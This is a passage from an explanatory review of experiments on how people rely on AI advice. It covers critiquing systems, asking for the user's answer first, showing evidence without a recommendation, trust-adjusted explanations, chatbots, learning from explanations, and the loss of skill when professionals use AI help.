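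The radiology result fits less well. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step format came with faulty reasoning that the radiologists could have spotted, yet they rejected wrong diagnoses no more often than the group with the standard output. One possible reason is that the reasoning didn't save them much work. The case descriptions averaged 55 words and the step-by-step explanations 189, so a radiologist could reread the description faster than they could read the explanation. An explanation might save more time with a real patient, whose file can run to hundreds of pages.

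An explanation can make users less likely to check advice by using up the time and attention they have for checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* interprets its eye-tracking results this way. Two participants found the explanations too wordy, and three never noticed them.

None of the experiments on moles, scans or competition entries measured how much effort it took people to check the advice, so this account of their results is an after-the-fact interpretation. The direct evidence comes mainly from experiments with mazes, where people can see that a route is wrong. A better test would give professionals the same advice with explanations that differed only in how quickly the professionals could verify them, and then count how many wrong recommendations they rejected.

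Even an easily checked explanation may also fail to expose wrong advice if it omits the relevant information. An officer who confirms every figure in an explanation still won't learn that the applicant has a new job, or that her religion influenced an LLM's recommendation without being mentioned. After checking the figures, the officer may feel more certain of a wrong recommendation.

Users have less reason to check an adviser's recommendations as the adviser becomes more accurate. If the bank's program improves from 95% to 99% accuracy, the expected loss on each recommendation falls from £15 to £3. Comparing the figures with the file then saves £1.20 on average but still costs £2, so the officer has good reason to stop doing it. The bank can keep the check worthwhile only by making it quicker or by reserving it for the applications where the program is most likely to be wrong.

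## Which designs get users to check the advice?

In most of the experiments so far, the program produced a finished recommendation and the user could only accept or reject it. Designers can change what the user sees and in what order. For example, a program can wait for the user to propose a plan before commenting, or present the evidence without recommending anything.

### Commenting on the user's plan

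In the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor brings a case to a diagnostic program and waits for its verdict, as the Greeks did at Delphi. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) partly blamed this arrangement, which was the usual one, for doctors' lack of interest in diagnostic programs. They had worked on INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosing illnesses in adults. Their next program, Quick Medical Reference, was much more interactive and gave the doctor more control, according to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*.

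A critiquing system comments on the user's own plan instead of proposing one first. An introduction to these systems by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends them for open-ended work, where giving a program complete knowledge is impractical, and for users unwilling to hand over their decisions.

One version of ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser from the second section, worked this way. The doctor entered a treatment plan, and the program compared it with the program's own plan and explained the differences. In the loan example, the officer would enter "approve", and the program would recommend against it because repayments would take 45% of the applicant's income. The officer would already have read the file and formed a view, which should make a bad objection easier to reject.

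Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether it matters who proposes a plan first. They gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which they had to decide whether to change an aircraft's route. Ten pilots used each version of a planning program:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
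- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

The sketching version is the closest to critiquing, because the pilot proposes and the computer gives feedback.

In the third case, the computer's suggestion was poor because the program treated weather forecasts as certain. Pilots know that storms can drift. In another case, a pilot using the sketching version said a storm could move further south than forecast, and he drew his southern route to allow for it. Layton and colleagues wanted to know whether pilots who saw the computer's suggestion first would fail to use this knowledge.

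Their companion report, *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, found that one of the three designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With ten pilots per design, that could mean four pilots against one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours on commercial aircraft, but flying experience apparently made no difference to how well they did. The researchers also expected sketching to have a drawback, because there are so many ways around a storm that a pilot working without suggestions may miss the one that saves the most fuel.

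The simplest critic tells users only that it disagrees. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 86 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, participants saw its answer next to the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, in which case they could change their minds. The table converts the results to errors per 1,000 pairs, of which the AI would get 75 wrong.

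| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person rejected right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Person accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Person and AI made the same mistake, so no advice appeared | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

People who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted less than half as much wrong advice. But in another 19 cases they had made the same mistake as the AI and received no warning, so more of the AI's errors went uncorrected in total (28 instead of 21). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The loan officer who asks for reasons only after a disagreement has the same problem, as does any critiquing system that comments only where its plan differs from the user's.

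### Asking for the user's answer first

Researchers call a design that interrupts quick decisions "cognitive forcing". In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions using decisions about nutrition. One delayed the AI's suggestion, another let people choose whether to see it, and a third made them give their own answer before seeing it. The third is a two-step workflow, whereas in a one-step workflow people see the suggestion from the start.

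The two-step workflow is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. The dermatology experiment in the previous section gives some reason to expect this to work, since physicians became less independent when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues found that the two-step workflow reduced overreliance more than an ordinary explanation did, and that people also reported trusting the AI less.

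Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite effect on overreliance. They asked 298 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 students and wrong about 4. About half the participants used each workflow, and about half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

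The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step workflow. Participants using it also took longer to finish the whole study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. People who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion, including when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had expected participants who didn't care much about the task to stick to their first choice.

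The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Buçinca and colleagues compared the two-step workflow with a one-step workflow that included an explanation, while Spillner and colleagues tested both workflows with and without explanations. The newer result also depends on just four wrong predictions, which were the same for all participants. Spillner and colleagues also describe a third experiment, in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often in a two-step workflow. That could mean they rejected more wrong advice, more right advice, or both. So a bank can't assume that making officers answer first will reduce overreliance.

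The first answers are still worth collecting. Spillner and colleagues suggest starting with the two-step workflow to find out how people's judgement complements the AI's, then perhaps switching to a one-step workflow. A bank could use the two-step workflow for a month to learn which kinds of application its officers judge better than its program does.

Letting people choose whether to see the advice did not improve accuracy either. In another of Kokje's experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer. They pressed it for 27% of the pairs and followed the answer more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they chose to see it when they were undecided.

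In another experiment, people always saw the AI's answer but could also request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for about 13% of the pairs and were then less likely to follow the advice. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for the score when they already doubted the answer. This scepticism hurt when the advice was right, so the score didn't help overall.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

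The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2023 that programs should often make no recommendation. In his "evaluative AI", a program narrows the choice to the most likely options and helps the user explore the evidence for and against each. For a loan application, it might list the applicant's savings as evidence for approval, and her high repayments and new job as evidence against. He intended this for important, infrequent decisions, where people have time to do this.

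Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea by asking people to estimate the chance that someone earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people. They were in five groups:

- The first group had no help.
- The second saw the AI's estimate.
- The third saw the evidence for and against.
- The fourth saw both the estimate and the evidence.
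- The evaluative AI group saw no estimate and could press one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against.

Kornowicz scored each estimate by squaring its difference from the correct answer, which was 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores were better, and confident mistakes were penalized heavily: an estimate of 80% scored 0.04 if the person did earn more and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% scored 0.25 and earned no bonus, while a perfect score earned £6.

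Evaluative AI did not significantly improve the estimates. Participants made little use of the evidence, and their accounts of how they decided resembled those of people using ordinary AI advice. A design that shows evidence only when people press a button depends on their wanting to see it, and the experiments on avoided explanations show that they often don't.

In an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, the same approach improved decisions without slowing them. Participants used six facts to classify house prices as low, medium or high, and some evidence was visible from the start. Displaying the evidence may therefore be better than hiding it behind buttons, although the two experiments also differed in their tasks and payments.

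Removing the recommendation may also make little difference, because users can still work out what it was. Kornowicz produced the evidence with SHAP, so someone who sees long bars in favour and short ones against can easily guess what the AI would have recommended.

### Sources, contradictions and warnings

People who ask an LLM a question usually want an answer, so a list of evidence may not satisfy them, but designers can change what comes with the answer. In 2025 Kim and colleagues gave people right and wrong LLM answers, some with explanations or sources. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, report that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. People who saw explanations also thought the answers were better and asked fewer follow-up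 questions.

Explanations helped in the maze experiments when they made answers easier to check, and citing a source also makes an answer easier to check. An inconsistency can reveal an error without any outside information. If an LLM puts an applicant's repayments at 45% of income in one sentence and 35% in the next, the officer knows that at least one figure is wrong. Designers can't add useful inconsistencies on purpose, but they can avoid hiding those that occur. An LLM that rewrites a draft to make it more fluent might remove the contradiction and leave the error.

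Showing sources doesn't always work. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues review, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Sources also help only people who look at them. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for submitting documents that cited cases an AI had invented. Few of the studies measured whether people became suspicious or checked anything, so it is often unclear why a design changed their final decisions.

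General warnings have weak and mixed effects. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where an AI tends to fail was more promising, since it helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A bank could tell its officers that the program often misjudges people with irregular incomes, so they would know which recommendations to check.

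### Splitting the advice into parts

When an AI combines several kinds of information, its final answer can hide conflicts between them. An AI that advises on loans might rate an applicant as low-risk from her bank statements and high-risk from her application form, yet display only "approve". Showing the loan officer both assessments would seem to be a useful warning.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people, who judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the verdict more.

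| Cars | What people did | Combined verdict only | Separate assessments shown too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessments agreed | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| | Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| | Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The researchers had predicted that the separate assessments would help most when the two disagreed. Instead, people ignored disagreement and treated agreement as confirmation, even though both assessments came from the same model and could easily share a mistake.

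The extra information still made people slightly more accurate, because the AI was usually right and they followed it more. Accuracy was 61.8% with the combined verdict alone and 66.9% with separate assessments and explanations. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%. Across the whole experiment, participants overruled about two right verdicts for every wrong one. To meet the break-even condition, more than half of the verdicts they overruled would have had to be wrong.

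*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* proposes showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. Neither idea has supporting evidence yet, but the second addresses a plausible reason for the result, which is that participants couldn't tell whether a conflict mattered. They got no feedback on which of their decisions were right, so they couldn't learn this from experience. Disagreement might well predict errors in a real product, but the experiment was designed to remove that connection.

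Even when people notice a warning, it may not help them tell good advice from bad. In an earlier experiment by Lu and colleagues, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong.

### Adjusting explanations to the user's trust

The designs so far treat every user alike, but one user may need persuading to accept correct advice and another may need a reason to doubt wrong advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted the explanation to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. They tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from their symptoms.

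Each person worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. (These rates cover only problems where the doctor had first given a different answer from the AI.)

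When a user's trust rating fell below 5, the AI's next answer came with a short argument in its favour. When the rating was above 8, the answer came with one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, which Srinivasan and Thomason call a counter-explanation. The supporting arguments reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13–31%, depending on the task and the AI. The counter-explanations reduced overreliance at high trust by 10–23%. Accuracy improved in both cases, so neither method just traded one kind of error for the other. Showing supporting arguments on every problem was less effective and made the doctors less accurate.

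Extra time may explain part of the benefit, because people who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In a separate test on the science questions, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high, even though no explanation was shown. Showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds *before* the answer did not help when trust was low, so a delay is apparently more useful when people have something to think about.

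The samples were small, with 20 doctors or 30 lay people in each group. The explanations could also have changed people's trust, so the high-trust and low-trust cases may not be fully comparable across groups.

The design would be hard to use in a bank. It needs an up-to-date trust rating, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably estimate trust from people's behaviour alone. Participants also learned after each problem whether the AI had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

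### Letting users question the program

MYCIN's developers wanted doctors to be able to ask questions in ordinary English, and LLMs have made this easy. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether asking questions this way helps, using ten loan applications and an AI that was right about seven of them. The 306 participants each made a decision, saw the AI's prediction, and decided again.

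The first group saw only the prediction. The second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. The third got the same explanations from a chatbot with buttons. The fourth group's chatbot also compared the AI's reasons with the three facts the participant had called most important, an idea based on evaluative AI. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot that used GPT-4.

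The table uses two measures from the first section: relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer despite wrong advice) and relative AI reliance (correcting a wrong answer after getting right advice).

| Help with the prediction | Relative self-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
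| Chatbot with buttons | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that discussed the user's reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and the GPT-4 chatbot did this significantly more than the dashboard. Chatbot users spent almost three times as long as people with no explanations, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. Chatbot users were also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which facts had influenced the AI's advice.

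He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Participants could choose their questions, but all the answers explained how the AI had reached its prediction. Someone who gets fluent replies to five questions may feel they have checked the advice, although none of the replies contains independent evidence about the applicant.

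### Comparing the designs

The table shows only the direction of each effect because these experiments used different tasks, and few measured everything a buyer would want to know.

| Design | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Time | People tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User answers first | Less in 2021, more in 2026 | No clear change | Longer | Mostly lay people; veterinary radiologists for agreement only |
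| Advice only after disagreement | Less when shown, but more of the AI's errors got through | Less | Needs a second decision after a disagreement | Crowd workers |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | No longer in Le's experiment | Lay people |
| Sources with LLM answers | Less | Unclear | Depends on whether people open them | Lay people |
| Advice split into parts | More | Less | Unclear | Crowd workers |
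| Explanations adjusted to trust | Less at high trust | Less at low trust | Adds a wait | Lay people and doctors |
| Chatbot | More | Less | Much longer | Lay people |

Splitting the advice and adding a chatbot mainly made people agree with the AI more. That improves accuracy when the AI is better than its users, but an organisation could get the same result more easily by telling users to accept the advice. The trust-adjusted explanations are the most promising for appropriate reliance because they reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they also need the most information about the user.

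All participants in the experiments on face matching, used cars, evaluative AI and the 2026 comparison of workflows came from Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for small payments. Srinivasan and Thomason also recruited their doctors there, and rejected data from people whose diagnoses were close to random guesses, in case they had lied about being doctors. The used-car researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Professionals may be better able to check advice because they know more, but they also face queues and deadlines, so it is hard to predict whether these designs would work better or worse for them.

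Users' preferences are an unreliable way to choose between the designs. In the 2021 study, the two-step workflow reduced overreliance, but people reported less trust in the AI when they used it. In He's study, participants tended to trust the AI more with a chatbot. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people shopping for cars were more satisfied with an LLM search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A bank testing several designs should therefore include some applications that it knows the program gets wrong, and count how many of those errors its officers catch with each design before it asks which one they liked.

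## Do users learn from explanations, or lose skill by following advice?

Checking advice takes skill, and working with an adviser every day might build that skill or let it fade. Michie hoped that programs would teach their users, and his example was a 1970s project on soybean diseases at the University of Illinois.

The researchers wanted a program that could tell 19 common diseases apart using 35 features of a plant and its surroundings. They built two versions. For one, they questioned Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, and wrote down his rules. For the other, a computer worked out rules from 307 plants with confirmed diagnoses. On 376 new plants, Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time (about 64 mistakes) and the computer's more than 99% (one mistake). Jacobsen worked hard on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93%. He then adopted the computer's rules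 as his reference material, and was still using them when Michie described the case in the mid-1980s.

Michie thought the rules were valuable in themselves because a specialist could consult them without running the program. This was possible only because Jacobsen could read them. But a specialist can consult rules without learning them, and Michie doesn't report whether Jacobsen became better at diagnosing plants without the rules in front of him.

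### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie proposed a standard that would settle such questions. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise his three criteria for programs that learn:

- Weak: the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the program also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong: the program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the same data.

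The neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths would meet only the weak criterion. Quinlan's chess tree would presumably meet the strong criterion too, since it was an explicit set of tests, but a chess master could learn nothing from it. The ultra-strong criterion measures what people can do, whereas Michie's test for the human window relied on an expert's opinion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends the ultra-strong criterion as a central objective for programs that make scientific discoveries.

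Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to demonstrate ultra-strong learning. They tried it with 43 cognitive science students and an invented chemistry problem, which was the relation "is a grandparent of" in disguise, with codes replacing people's names and made-up relations replacing "mother" and "father". One group of 22 students had to work out the rule from a few positive and negative examples. Thirteen proposed a rule, and only one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. Their average rose to 5.24 after they saw the rule that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples.

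This meets Michie's criterion, although people who have failed to find a rule will naturally do better once they are told it. The students also had a good background in logic and answered the questions immediately afterwards. The finding that some rules are hard to discover but easy to use is more interesting, because people can learn most from a program in such cases.

A separate experiment with 78 students suggests why some rules are easier to use than others. The students read short logical rules that defined family relations, some of them in code, and tried to name each relation. Those who correctly named the grandparent rule got an average of 6.56 of the 7 questions about it right, compared with 5.04 for those who misnamed it. Perhaps connecting the rule to a familiar idea helped them apply it, or perhaps the better students were better at both tasks. The first possibility would also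 help explain why Quinlan's tree baffled the chess master.

### Correct explanations that made people worse

Even a correct explanation can leave people worse off. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) first tried to teach people noughts and crosses, but found no consistent effect in three trials. Many of the adults already played well, and the school pupils found the explanations overwhelming.

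The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming one of nine territories and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. The winning sets match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice this. A program learned how to win, and the researchers turned its strategy into words and pictures. The strategy depends on "pairs", in which a player has claimed two territories in a winning set and the third is still free.

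- To win in one move, complete a set.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, in a position where you can create two pairs after your opponent blocks it.

Participants answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions, and then answered 15 more. During practice, everyone learned which moves were right, but only some also saw the program's explanations. Ai and colleagues analysed 58 online participants who had started with middling scores, half of whom had seen explanations. Those who had seen them did better on two-move wins and worse on three-move wins than those who had not, with no clear difference on one-move wins.

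Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. First, the explanation must save the person some work. People can see a one-move win for themselves, so stating the rule saves them nothing. For a two-move win, counting pairs is quicker than imagining every reply the opponent could make.

The other limit is on how complicated the rule can be. Ai and colleagues treat learning as a search through all the rules a person might be considering. If a rule has *n* clauses, each built from one of *m* templates with at most *j* conditions, and there are *p* basic concepts, the number of possible rules is about

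*m*^*n* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*).

The Island Game had four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³, or 32. Two clauses give about a thousand possible rules, four give about a million, and the seven in the full rule for a three-move win give about 34 billion. When participants described their strategies in words, the online group seemed able to express about two clauses, and a group of university students about four. Nobody described the three-move strategy well.

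Someone who learns only part of a rule can do worse than someone who never saw it. A player who remembers "make one pair" but forgets the rest may create a pair in the wrong place, when a little thought would have led to a better move. This account is plausible, but the limits of two and four clauses come from the same experiment they are meant to explain, so a new game would test them better. The online groups had 29 people each, and there were too few students to show a reliable effect.

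Ai and colleagues suggest teaching complicated strategies in small pieces, starting with the simplest, an approach similar to Michie's hierarchies of small rules. For example, a loan officer could learn what counts as a high repayment burden before learning how it combines with the applicant's time in their job.

### Explanations without a recommendation

The people in these games were trying to learn, but users of an advisory system usually just want to make a decision, and anything they learn is a by-product. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this incidental learning with questions about food.

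Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every fact came up in three questions about different meals, and participants answered the first without help, the second with help, and the third without help again.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

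(later accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy).

Somebody who went from 60% to 70% would score 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If accuracy fell, the score is the change divided by the first accuracy instead. The table shows the average improvement in three experiments. The last column covers other facts that the same people learned with no help from the AI except being told whether their answer was right.

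| What the AI provided | Improvement with the AI | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 39% | 12% | 16% |
| Explanation only | 42% | 34% | 14% |

In an experiment on choosing meals, AI recommendations with explanations improved people's decisions but taught them no more than being told "correct" or "not quite". Making people answer before they saw the recommendation did not help them learn either. People learned only when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation and left them to work out which meal it supported. A repeat of the experiment with new participants had the same result.

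The likely reason is that people who have the answer don't need to think about the explanation. Without a recommendation, "avocados are a significant source of fat" is useful only to someone who checks which meal contains avocado. A loan adviser could likewise show that repayments are 45% of income and that the bank's limit is 40%, without recommending refusal. But people who enjoy mental effort learned more from this design than people who don't (39% compared with 26%), so it may do less for the users who most need a push to think.

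People also learned about as much from the same explanations in an ordinary quiz, where they answered first and were then told whether they were right and why. A bank that only wants to train its staff could use a quiz. Explanations without a recommendation have the advantage of also helping staff with the decision at hand.

The experiments had important limits. The AI was always right, and the last question came only minutes after the help. Green arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design but to the recommended answer in the other AI designs, which may have contributed to the difference in results. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) looked for longer-lasting effects in an image-classification task. Explanations considerably improved performance while people had the AI's help, but did not notably improve long-term knowledge transfer.

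### Right advice with wrong reasons

An explanation that people think about carefully could also teach them something false. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Don't Be Fooled* by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six pictures alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. GPT-4o's advice was always right, but one group got explanations describing features of the wrong style. At the end, everyone described the three styles in their own words, and an LLM graded the descriptions.

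| Help with the 12 pictures | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards | Change since the first test (points) | Grade for descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

The results of Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues do not support their conclusion that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 11 points higher on the final test than on their own first attempt. They scored 9 points lower than people who had seen correct explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant. Everyone who had used the AI did worse once it was gone, but this isn't a loss of skill, because the AI had been giving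 them the right answers.

People given the wrong explanations did, however, describe the styles significantly worse than people given only advice. Like Clancey's medical students, who held a false belief about glucose, someone with a false idea of Art Deco may get most cases right but is more likely to go wrong when teaching others or judging an unusual building.

Advice alone improved people's accuracy as much as advice with correct explanations. The advice was always right, so each recommendation worked like a labelled example, and people can learn from examples much as ID3 did. Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned little from recommendations, but they saw only one assisted question about each fact, whereas people in this study saw four buildings in each style. Gajos and Mamykina's comparison group also found out whether its answers were right.

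### Learning when to believe the adviser

Users can learn about the adviser as well as the subject. A loan officer who finds out which recommendations were wrong may notice that the program is often wrong about freelancers, and that its explanations in those cases tend to rely on a single month's income. The officer cannot discover this without outcome feedback, which reveals the right answer after each decision.

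In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro's review to see whether feedback made a difference. They used Vaccaro's strict test, which compares a person and an AI together with the better of the two alone. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is a standardised difference like Haag's, and is negative when the pair did worse.

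| Studies with explanations | Estimated *g* | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI clearly did worse together than the better of the two did alone. With both explanations and feedback, they were estimated to do better together, but the interval includes zero, so the combination may have had no advantage. There is somewhat stronger evidence that feedback improved results when people had explanations. The estimated gap between having feedback and not having it was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback had no clear effect in studies without explanations.

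Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This would help explain some disappointing results in earlier sections, because the participants who judged used cars and job candidates never found out which of their decisions were right.

But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more useful explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other features Vaccaro had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. That makes some alternative explanations less likely but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

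Most of the studies also gave people little time to learn. The typical study had one session with 30 decisions, and only three of the 10 studies with feedback looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time. An average over all 30 decisions includes the early ones, made before people had time to learn, so the benefit of feedback could be larger than estimated.

A bank can't give its officers immediate feedback on new loans, but it could have them practise with the program on old ones whose outcomes it knows. These would all be loans it had approved, so the officers would get little practice with the kinds of applicant it usually refuses.

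### Losing a skill

Loss of skill would weaken the case for having people check advice. Suppose a bank's program is right 95% of the time, and an officer corrects 40% of its errors but rejects 2% of its right advice. In 2,000 cases, the officer would correct 40 errors and introduce 38, so checking would slightly improve accuracy. If the officer got out of practice and corrected only 35% of errors, the officer would correct 35 and still introduce 38, and the bank would do better without the checks.

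The best-known evidence of such a loss among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during the examination. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

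The drop is worrying, but the study compared two periods and had no similar centres that never used AI. Changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might therefore explain the drop. The study also cannot show whether explanations would have helped, because the AI marked places on a screen and gave no reasons.

Experiments can address the comparison problem, although they usually study people learning a new skill rather than people who might lose an old one. In an Anthropic experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without AI help. According to the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster.

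Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens. Engineers who stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking the AI to explain concepts, still tended to learn, while those who handed the work over to it did not. But the engineers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have already been more curious or better programmers, and might have scored well anyway. The experiment is good evidence that access to the AI reduced learning on average, but we can't conclude from it that asking for explanations prevented the loss.

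The same problem affects several other experiments:

- Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI *raised* scores on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had used the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains once it was gone.
- In trials with 1,222 people in total, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.
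- *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for an AI's help with logic puzzles did worse once they could no longer get it. People who find puzzles hard are presumably also more likely to ask for help.

The pattern is consistent, and Gajos and Mamykina's experiments make a causal link more plausible because they assigned which participants saw an explanation without the answer. But their questions were about foods such as avocados and beans, so someone still needs to run the same comparison with programmers or doctors. One group would get only explanations from the AI, the other only solutions, and both would take a test without the AI some weeks later.

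Time spent on the task may matter as much as the kind of help. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who didn't. On one task, the students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average, and those with it worked for 5.9. Two days later, 41% of the students with AI help couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those without it. The students with AI help also scored lower on the whole quiz, which is more serious than forgetting a line of code.

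AI help doesn't always have this effect. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had trained with a code generator did as well as those who had trained without one when neither group could use it. A week later, the group that had trained with the generator did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. That group had also modified code by hand during training, which may have protected their learning, although the experiment did not test this.

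A hospital could try the same thing by having its doctors do some examinations each month without the AI. The doctors would get practice, and the hospital would see whether their detection rate was falling. Patients in those examinations would miss any benefit of the AI, so the hospital would need to limit how many it did this way or have the AI review the recordings afterwards.

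## Does the law require advice to be explained?

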